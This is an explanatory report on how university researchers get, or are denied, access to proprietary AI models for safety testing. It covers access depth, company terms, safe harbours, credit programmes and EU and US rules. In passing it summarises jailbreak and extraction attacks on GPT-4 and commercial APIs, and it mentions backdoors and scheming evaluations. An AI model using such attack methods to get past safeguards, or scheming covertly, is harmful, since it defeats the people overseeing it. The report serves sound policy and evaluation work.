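# Academic access to proprietary AI models for testing, and what it shows about a developer's transparency

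## What testing a proprietary AI model requires, and who decides

Most of the strongest AI models run only on the servers of the companies that built them. The developer of such a *proprietary*, or *closed*, model keeps its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Outsiders use the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets programs send requests and receive answers. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and examine its internal workings. University researchers study both kinds, but they can study a proprietary model only as far as its developer allows, and the developer is usually the party whose claims they want to check.

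### One claim, tested from outside

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health version of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, the company said the tool could help patients get medical advice that takes account of their circumstances. A group at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, wanted to know whether that advice would send people with an emergency to hospital. According to TechBriefly (2026), the researchers wrote 60 clinical scenarios in 21 specialties, and three physicians determined the right level of urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The group then ran each scenario through the tool under 16 conditions, such as a different race or gender or no health insurance, for a total of 960 conversations.

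The tool did not direct the user to an emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians judged to be emergencies, Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. It did well on moderate cases, according to NDTV, but its crisis alerts for users with suicidal thoughts appeared inconsistently. Clinicians invented the scenarios, so the failure rate among real patients may differ. OpenAI has said that the tool is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That narrows the company's claim but does little to rebut a result about when to go to hospital. *Nature Medicine* published the paper on 23 February, 47 days after the launch. It was the first independent safety evaluation of the tool, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

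A project like this needs six things, and the researchers control few of them.

| What the researchers need | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| An account | The developer, which picks the countries and the users |
| Permission to run tests | The developer, through its terms of use |
| Money | The university or a funder pays; the developer sets prices and usage limits |
| A version that stays the same | The developer, and occasionally a government |
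| Sight of the model's internals | The developer |
| The right to publish | The researchers, unless they have signed a contract that gives the developer a say |

*ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* reports that OpenAI had opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users and excluded the EU, Switzerland and the UK. A clinic in Zurich therefore had no official way to get an account and repeat the test.

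Testing a closed model requires a stable version. Testers assume that a model's name will still refer to the same system next month, but developers change their systems and have not always announced it (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June version in 2023, and the two versions' scores on the simple task of identifying prime numbers differed by as much as 60%. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can rerun the comparison. A developer could let users name an exact version, promise to keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give outsiders some reason to trust the promise, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did.

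Governments can also interrupt a study. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports that Anthropic could not separate those users from others in the roughly 90 minutes it had, so it switched both models off for everyone, including researchers. Both models returned on 1 July.

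### Four kinds of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses *evaluation* for any activity that measures or describes the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. *Red teaming* is a narrower activity, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. The Mount Sinai study was an evaluation, whereas a group that spent a month trying to get dangerous instructions out of the same tool would be red-teaming it. Access determines how deep either kind of test can go, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms for access from software testing.

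A tester with *black-box* access can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to prove that a failure exists, because a single example is sufficient, such as the tool advising a user with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to wait and see.

*Grey-box* access adds some internal signals. The most common are log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next piece of text. A tester can use them to see how close the model came to giving the right advice. Asking the chatbot for a percentage is unreliable, because a model cannot directly read its own output probabilities and, as Michaelov and colleagues note, the figure it types is not guaranteed to match them.

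*White-box* access gives an auditor a model's weights, its activations (the values it computes internally for a given input) and its gradients (which measure how the output would shift under small changes to the input or the weights). Casper and colleagues illustrate its use with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. Suppose an auditor worries that a model's answers will change once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. Without white-box access, the auditor can only try examples. With the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier can do this, that is stronger evidence against this kind of pandering than a large set of unbiased answers. The same method could check a triage tool for insurance status. A failure to detect something may only mean that the classifier is weak, though,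 and Casper and colleagues concede that the methods are imperfect.

*Outside-the-box* access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, internal test results and staff. Researchers can't tell from the weights whether the developer's own testers had already seen the missed emergencies, or what the company did about them. Access to training data can also help researchers find problems. Audits of widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Researchers can't query a model with documents alone, so this access can supplement the other kinds but not replace them.

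Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It exposes no trade secrets, costs little, and still works after the developer changes the training method. They also stress that an auditor can attribute black-box evidence to the system beyond dispute. That is true of the product as a whole but not of the model inside it, because a commercial chatbot wraps its model in hidden instructions, filters and often a search engine, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced an answer. ChatGPT Health certainly missed the emergencies, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the language model or something around it was at fault.

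Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits miss some things, including the developer's intentions and whether it follows good practice. They disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest, because they are defending a minimum level of access. The two groups mainly disagree about how much access auditors should have beyond that. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the stakes call for more scrutiny. Experiments that vary the depth of access can test Casper and colleagues' case better than argument.

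### Information and time

Depth is only one part of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they get. Its three Access Levels combine these parts. The paper focuses on tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, or build a biological weapon. It also aims to spell out what "appropriate" access means in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for such access without defining it.

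| | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's raw reasoning text; a switch to turn filters off | The developer's standing instructions to the model; topics in the training data; brief assertions about internal tests; how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | Adds settings and tool configurations, and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
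| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct inspection of the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

An ordinary academic with a paid account has less access than even AL1 provides. They can test the commercial product only after release, with its filters in place. Charnock and colleagues say this matters for their kind of test because safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and usage limits may stop the tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

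Even invited testers' access fell short of the scheme. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model, though they relied on public information and could have missed private arrangements.

More access of one kind can partly make up for less of another. For example, log-probabilities reduce the random variation in results, so a tester who has only a few days can reach a firm conclusion from fewer samples. But some flaws, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), are very hard to find through queries, even for a tester who has the entire training set. Extensive documentation is also of little use to a tester who has only a week to read it.

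Papers already define the levels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the London defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute with support from Google, adopted the three levels. It puts the model's raw reasoning text and the developer's standing instructions at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. What a company means by "AL1 access" therefore depends on which definition it uses.

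### Who does the testing

Cen and Alur classify auditors by who hires them. Internal auditors work for the company, external auditors are independent but hired by it for the audit, and third-party auditors are neither employed nor hired by it. Hurel and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, for any organisation distinct from the developer. Under Cen and Alur's stricter definition, "third-party" is the category that fits academics best, at least when the developer doesn't pay them for the test.

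Specialist evaluation organisations are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. METR measures how well models carry out substantial general tasks, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the model's developers did not intend. Such groups sometimes get access to a model before its public release. However, Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually share non-public information under one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Experts whom a developer hires directly, for instance as red teamers, are closer to the developer and less independent.

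Government institutes have more standing but still need the developer to grant them access. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by Hurel and colleagues' count. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to chosen organisations in April 2026, the UK institute tested it. Of eight cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe whose officials spoke to reporters, only Germany's had even opened talks with Anthropic about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The UK institute's access was also uncertain. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models. It did get to test OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and published results on 1 December.

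Academics cover a wider range of subjects than any specialist body. Hurel and colleagues list evaluation organisations that work on scheming, general capability, auditing and cybersecurity, but none that works on emergency medicine. A medical school has physicians who can write the test cases and determine the right answers. Academics can also study questions that no developer would pay for, and referees review their work before a journal publishes it. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and was not involved in the Mount Sinai study, said that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional".

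Academic researchers usually lack money, early access and security clearance. A few firms and elite institutions, mostly in the Global North, hold most of the access to leading models and computing power, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and researchers at poorer universities often use free tiers or older models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers show their most hazardous test reports, such as those on biology, only to evaluators with strong security measures, and a typical university department would struggle to qualify.

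### Open-weight models as a substitute

Academics who cannot get access to a closed model can download an open one, and for much research they should. Their copy never changes, and they can run it without any surrounding product and inspect its internals. Some of what they learn also applies to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first built against an open model.

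But testing an open model cannot confirm or refute a claim about ChatGPT Health, which has its own instructions and filters. The only way to check the claim is to test that product. Hundreds of millions of people use the closed chatbots, while software developers use a mix of open and closed models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, although closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025.

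Open models also trail the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. Even a three-month lag matters to anyone worried about what the newest models can do.

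Most people who download Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family, lack the hardware to run it. It takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips. Open weights also do not provide outside-the-box access. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full recipe for its training data.

So many claims can be tested only with the developer's permission, and developers have respectable reasons to give it sparingly. Hurel and colleagues list the theft of a model and the accidental exposure of secrets among the risks of letting testers in, and a skilled tester can work out some details of a model's architecture from log-probabilities alone. A company may therefore give the same explanation for refusing access whether it is protecting its model or hiding a problem. A company may also agree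 but allow only a week and a narrow brief. This raises two questions that need different evidence: what a given kind of access makes it possible to find out, and what the decision to grant it reveals about the company.

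## Company terms and research programmes: what the documents and the researchers say

Developers publish most of their conditions for outside testing in terms of service, usage policies, application forms for research credits, and the rules of bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. In 2024, two groups compared these documents across companies and asked researchers what happened when they tested models anyway. Some of the documents have since changed, but the problems the groups described are still useful for checking the 2026 terms.

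### Two comparisons from 2024

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection and Cohere sold access to closed language models, Midjourney sold access to a closed image generator, and Meta let people download Llama 2. The researchers recorded whether each company promised not to sue good-faith testers, whether it gave reasons when it blocked someone, and whether it heard appeals. They also listed the companies that, to their knowledge, had suspended someone doing public-interest research.

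| Developer | Promise not to sue testers | Reasons for blocking a user | Appeals | Known suspension of a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and model safety research of unclear scope | None found | Yes | Yes |
| Google | None | Some | None found | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only; the company alone judges good faith | None found | None found | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only; the company alone judges good faith | None found | None found | No |
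| Inflection | None | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | None found | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed stress tests if the tester reported harmful results | None found | None found | No |

More than 350 people signed the open letter that accompanied the paper in March 2024. The 23 authors weren't neutral, since they did this kind of testing themselves, and one of them, the artist Reid Southen, had lost several Midjourney accounts over it. They based their account of how researchers behave on informal discussions with one another and with colleagues, and they admit that this sample is skewed. It leaves out everyone who decided that testing wasn't worth the risk, and those are the people it would be most useful to hear from.

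Harrington and Vermeulen's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), supported by the Mozilla Foundation, covers much of the same ground. They read company documents and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024, and updated the company material in August. They don't say how many interviews they did. They covered the same developers except Meta, because nobody needs Meta's permission to study a model they have downloaded. Their evidence on suspensions comes largely from Longpre and colleagues, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence on that point. Their own checks sometimes gave a different answer. For example, they couldn't verify that Midjourney had an appeals process.

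The Mozilla-funded study found that none of the six developers shared information about how people used their models, and most did not make clear which version of a model a researcher was testing. Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that developers acted as gatekeepers who could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened them less commercially. Neither study shows that a company turned down a particular proposal because it feared the result, and a rejected applicant who was given no reason would have no way to show this.

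### What the terms forbid

A researcher with a ChatGPT account in Europe has agreed to several documents. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* incorporate its usage policies, a policy on sharing and publication, and further terms for particular services. The *Service terms*, which OpenAI updated on 13 November 2026, override the main agreement where the two conflict. Separate business terms cover the API. Most clauses that matter to testers appear in more than one of these documents, with slightly different wording.

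All six developers in the Mozilla-funded study prohibited uses that break the law, harm others or generate harmful content such as violent or sexual material. But safety testing often consists of trying to elicit such content. For example, Longpre and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 would give instructions for making weapons and narcotics. Researchers have to ask for the instructions to find this out.

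OpenAI forbids users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations" or to circumvent usage limits. Zheng-Xin Yong, who co-wrote the safe-harbour paper, showed with colleagues in 2023 that requests in languages with little training data could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Read literally, the clause covers that study and every other successful jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training), even if the request used to demonstrate it is harmless. It would also bar a researcher from opening a second account to collect a large enough sample of answers.

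*Reverse engineering.* Users may not try to discover the "underlying components" of OpenAI's models, algorithms or systems, except where the law overrides the ban. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also rule out "model extraction or stealing attacks". Harrington and Vermeulen cite a 2024 paper by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, which showed that a commercial API's logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, reveal proprietary information about the model. The clause would deter a repeat of that work. It could also deter someone who only wants to know whether a failure came from the model or from a product's hidden instructions, since those instructions are arguably an underlying component too.

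OpenAI's general consumer terms, like the European ones, forbid users to extract data or output "automatically or programmatically". This would cover work like that of Nasr and colleagues, who recovered training data from commercial language models at scale in 2023, which takes a very large number of automated queries. It also covers much more modest projects. Anyone repeating Mount Sinai's 960 conversations with ChatGPT Health would naturally write a script, but running it through an ordinary consumer account would breach the terms. Holding the conversations by hand is allowed but slow.

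Users may not use OpenAI's output to develop models that compete with the company's own. The clause is probably aimed at commercial rivals, but a research group that trains a small open model on ChatGPT's answers to see whether biases pass from one model to the next would have to guess whether its model "competes". One version of OpenAI's business agreement includes a "Permitted Exception" to the ban, but the list of restrictions in its consumer terms does not.

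OpenAI bars use in countries under a US embargo. A university in Tehran therefore cannot use an account there to check how ChatGPT answers medical questions in Persian, even though Persian readers in other countries rely on the answers. Individual products can have tighter limits. ChatGPT Health, for example, initially excluded the EU, Switzerland and the UK.

The clauses don't stop testing, since researchers carried out and published every real study named here. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But they also report that researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, and that some choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or test text rather than images because a disturbing image is more likely to get them into trouble. If that's right, published studies cover the worst failures least. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and it can't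 be estimated from their sample.

Other developers' terms posed similar problems in 2024. Google's bug bounty covered the extraction of training data but not prompts that made the model produce prohibited content, which Google sent to a separate reporting channel. Midjourney's terms were the most aggressive. The company warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen had been testing whether Midjourney's software reproduced copyrighted images, so the warning bore directly on his research.

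### Suspension and appeal

For most academics the practical threat is losing an account that their other projects also depend on. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at four companies, most often Midjourney. They understandably withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but this means nobody can check whether the suspensions were unfair. In the documented case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts, without warning or explanation, while he was investigating what he and Gary Marcus later called a visual plagiarism problem. It gave no refunds, so he lost hundreds of dollars, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

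OpenAI's current European terms give users more protection. The company may suspend or close an account if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that the user broke the rules, that the law requires it, or that the use could cause harm. With some exceptions, it will make reasonable efforts to give notice before terminating an account. Users who think the company made a mistake can appeal to its support staff, but there is no deadline for a reply. Private users can go to a local court. Anyone whose use counts as commercial or business use must sue in San Francisco, and OpenAI limits its liability to the past year's fees or $100, whichever is greater. The terms don't specify whether a university researcher counts as a private or business user.

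The same list of prohibitions makes an exception for legally protected reverse engineering but none for research. Researchers would have to find one elsewhere, for example in a separate disclosure policy. OpenAI has said in its publication policy that it thinks it important that outsiders can evaluate its models. Longpre and colleagues emailed the address OpenAI provided to ask how that fitted with the usage policy, and received no reply.

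The public knows almost nothing about whose accounts AI companies ban. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Most presumably belonged to spammers, fraudsters and people in unsupported countries, but nobody outside the company knows how many belonged to researchers. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen suggested that companies publish how often, and why, they act against registered researchers.

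### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary commitments. One is a *legal safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or threaten to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised, which matters under US computer-misuse law, and would waive any of its terms that conflict with it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith. The promise doesn't cover criminal liability, because a company can't waive it.

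"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" is most concerned with who decides what counts as good faith. Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for security research, such as work on unauthorised access to accounts, but both kept "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who had embarrassed the company would therefore depend on its opinion of their motives. Under the paper's proposal, the researcher could justify their conduct in court.

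A *technical safe harbour* protects researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow the rules, and would promise not to limit research because the findings might hurt it. It would also set up an independent and timely review of proposals and restore accounts it had suspended wrongly. Southen would have needed both commitments, because a promise not to sue would not have restored his access, and working accounts alone would have left him at risk of a lawsuit under Midjourney's terms.

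In return, researchers would test only the systems that the company had opened to testing, avoid harming users, and stop and report at once if they came across private data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This has long been ordinary practice in computer security. The proposal would extend it to flaws that usage policies forbid people to look for, such as a model producing hate speech or dangerous instructions.

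After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour in late January 2024 to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This is the clearest case of a developer adopting any part of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope ambiguous. When Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed OpenAI's process for reporting safety flaws later that year, they still couldn't tell whether the protection applied.

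### The problem of telling testers from attackers

Developers have a serious objection to the technical safe harbour. As Harrington and Vermeulen put it, a malicious actor and a safety researcher trying to exploit a flaw look the same from the developer's side. A doctoral student testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent types the same words as someone who wants to make one, and automated monitoring is based only on those words. If the company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would learn to make the same claim.

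Longpre and colleagues' main reply is that protection should depend on what people do, not who they are. An attacker won't report the flaw, wait 90 days and document the test, so they gain nothing from the promise. This works well for the legal safe harbour, because a court looks at the conduct afterwards. It works less well for account suspensions, because the company has to decide while the suspicious prompts are still arriving, before the tester has reported the flaw or waited 90 days.

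For accounts, they propose that someone vouch for the researcher in advance. Universities, government bodies or nonprofits could receive their own API keys, give access to researchers they trust and answer for any misuse. The company would keep some control but no longer choose individual researchers. It would still choose the partner organisations, though, and the authors admit that a company could pick a handful of friendly ones.

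They also sketch a version that relies on registration. Before starting, a researcher would file their name, API key, institution, timeline and the prohibited topics they planned to test. If monitoring then flagged an account with no registration on file, the company could suspend it. If the researcher had registered, the company would check whether they belonged to a recognised institution, whether the suspicious prompts matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. If it still had doubts, it could suspend the account but would have to explain the decision to the institution. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days.

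This would probably work for a university laboratory, but it would do little for Southen, an independent artist who would fail the check on institutions. It also requires researchers to tell the developer in advance what they're looking for. Longpre and colleagues would have an independent body help to agree the list of institutions, such as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public scheme that shares computing power with researchers. But the company would hold the file itself. A developer that knows which topics a critic plans to test could quietly fix those flaws first. That isn't a bad outcome for users, but the published study would then give too good a picture of the model.

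Companies can also control the setting in which testing takes place. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied special versions of their APIs for a public red-teaming event with 2,244 participants. People worked on secure laptops under disclosure rules, with high usage limits, and weren't banned for inappropriate prompts. So the companies can switch off enforcement when they know where the prompts come from. But most research projects last months, not the few days of a conference. Harrington and Vermeulen also warn that a company offering a special research version might serve researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses. They recommend that anyone testing a deployed product use the ordinary commercial route, where the ordinary terms apply.

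In 2025 Longpre and a wider group returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, this time starting with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include safe harbours, and a shared channel that passes a report to every developer it may affect. Attacks often carry over from one model to another, so a researcher who reports one only to the company whose model they tested leaves other developers exposed.

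### Credits for testing

Testing costs money, and in 2024 three of the six closed developers ran programmes that gave outsiders API credits. Anthropic offered $1,000 in credits for work on safety and alignment (making models act as people intend) and assessed applications on the first Monday of each month. Its grant did not exempt researchers from the usage policy or allow fine-tuning. OpenAI took four to six weeks to review proposals on subjects such as fairness, misuse and robustness, and did not notify unsuccessful applicants. Cohere supported academics who aimed to produce peer-reviewed work, but it gave no timetable for reviewing applications.

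The company chose the recipients in every case. Applicants had to describe themselves and their research, which is a reasonable thing for a funder to ask but also lets a developer pass over awkward projects. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. This impression is not based on a count of approvals, but OpenAI's own record of choosing testers gives it some support. The company acknowledged that the people it picked to test GPT-4 before release were mostly English-speaking academics from the US, Canada and the UK. These testers also worked under strong expectations of confidentiality, because OpenAI, like its competitors, did not want news of a model's abilities to leak.

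The NAIRR pilot put a public body in charge of selection. Researchers applied through the US National Science Foundation for resources donated by companies. OpenAI gave up to $1.25 million in credits, including $1 million for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits, along with access to models including GPT-4 for work on trustworthy AI. Anthropic supported ten researchers on climate projects but ruled out evaluations of its model, Claude. Only researchers based in the US could apply.

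### Free access for scientists

Anthropic's restriction points to a distinction that matters more in 2026 than it did then. A company can give academics a model as a research tool, for example to analyse data or write code, or it can let them study the model itself. It can call both "research access" in a press release, but only the second helps anyone check the company's claims.

The larger programmes of 2026 are mostly of the first kind. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes a scheme that began in May 2025, gives scientists free Claude credits, and has added 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners. WashU (2026) reported that Ziqi Xu, a doctoral student at the university in St. Louis, had won a place with credits over six months. Anthropic selects people for their contributions to science, the potential impact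 of the project and the likelihood that AI will speed it up. Xu is studying when AI agents in a clinic should act, which is a question about AI safety in medicine, so the distinction isn't perfectly clear. But an application to show that Claude gives dangerous medical advice would score poorly on the last of Anthropic's criteria, whether AI will speed up the work.

OpenAI's programme is much bigger. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced on 29 July that 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers would get free access to its models. A successful applicant could invite four colleagues, and each would have a year of access roughly equivalent to the $200-a-month Pro plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). By 10 August more than 13,000 people had applied, on behalf of up to 65,000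 users. OpenAI put new applicants on a waiting list and held a lottery for the first 10,000 seats.

OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 researchers on 16 November and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Each grant is now smaller, covering the recipient and up to two collaborators on the cheaper Plus plan, so the new grants could reach 150,000 people.

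This offer is generous for a biologist who wants help with her data, but of limited use to someone who wants to test ChatGPT. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers* reported at the launch that the programme included no API credits. Without the API, a tester cannot easily send thousands of identical prompts, fix the settings or collect log-probabilities. Testers can still type questions into the chat window, and the eligibility rules do not forbid a computer scientist from studying ChatGPT itself. But OpenAI's help page for the programme, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, does not exempt such research from the usage policies.

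OpenAI also limits applicants to faculty members and postdoctoral researchers with a relevant publication in the past three years, in biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth science, engineering, mathematics or physics. The list omits medicine, as well as psychology, law and education, where a chatbot's errors affect many ordinary users and academics know how to recognise them. OpenAI may study participants' account activity to learn how people use ChatGPT, and will publish any findings only in aggregate. By default, it won't train its models on their data.

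At $200 a month, a year of Pro-level use for the first 10,000 seats would be worth about $24 million at list price. OpenAI's NAIRR gift for safety, evaluation and social research in 2024 was at most $1 million. The comparison gives only a rough sense of priorities, because list price overstates what a seat costs OpenAI, the gifts are two years apart, and the company's own programme for testers was in addition to the NAIRR money. Free ChatGPT for scientists is weak evidence of OpenAI's openness to scrutiny, since a company might run such a scheme whether it welcomed criticism or simply wanted scientists to get used to its product.

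### Models released only to chosen organisations

Some models never reach the programmes described so far. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 200 chosen organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and giving it to defenders before attackers is a sensible precaution. But this also meant that the company picked nearly everyone who could check its account of the model. Academics outside those organisations could not reproduce any results, whatever the usage policy said and however many credits they had.

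## Laws and official agreements on outside access

The law could help researchers whom a developer turns away by requiring the developer to give outsiders access or by protecting people who test without permission. As of the end of 2026, the European Union requires developers to give access to testers whom EU officials appoint. US federal law has no such requirement and gives only piecemeal protection to those who test without permission.

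### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them and carry out adversarial tests, but the Act does not entitle outside researchers to take part. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. An academic could be one of the experts, but the Commission picks them and decides what they examine. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

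The safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the details on outside testing. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the Code a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

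Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a new model for the four risks the Code singles out: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The evaluators should get "adequate access", which can include the model's activations, gradients and logits, its chains of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers) and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get information such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, and enough time, for example at least 20 business days. But all of this applies only "as appropriate". A company can argue, often correctly, that a test of manipulation needs no gradients, so evaluators can use the list to negotiate for access but cannot count on getting everything on it.

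A signatory can skip the required external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as a reasonable search. A signatory that finds no evaluators can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

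The Code's post-release provisions are more useful to academics. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided that the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

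This comes close to the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, and it also limits the company's control over publication, which their proposal hardly addressed. However, it protects only evaluators the company has accepted, so it would not cover someone like Reid Southen, who tested an image generator on his own initiative.

A university group could qualify under the Code if it had expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models and sound information security, and agreed to keep commercial secrets. A relevant doctorate or peer-reviewed publications count as signs of expertise. A psychology department that studies persuasion would have a good case for testing manipulation, and a virology laboratory might have one for biological weapons if its computer security were good enough. The physicians at Mount Sinai would struggle to qualify, because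 missed emergencies are not among the four risks. The developer judges the applications, and the Code gives rejected groups no right of appeal. Researchers who study social media platforms have a stronger position, because the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a statutory route to data.

### American texts on auditors

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

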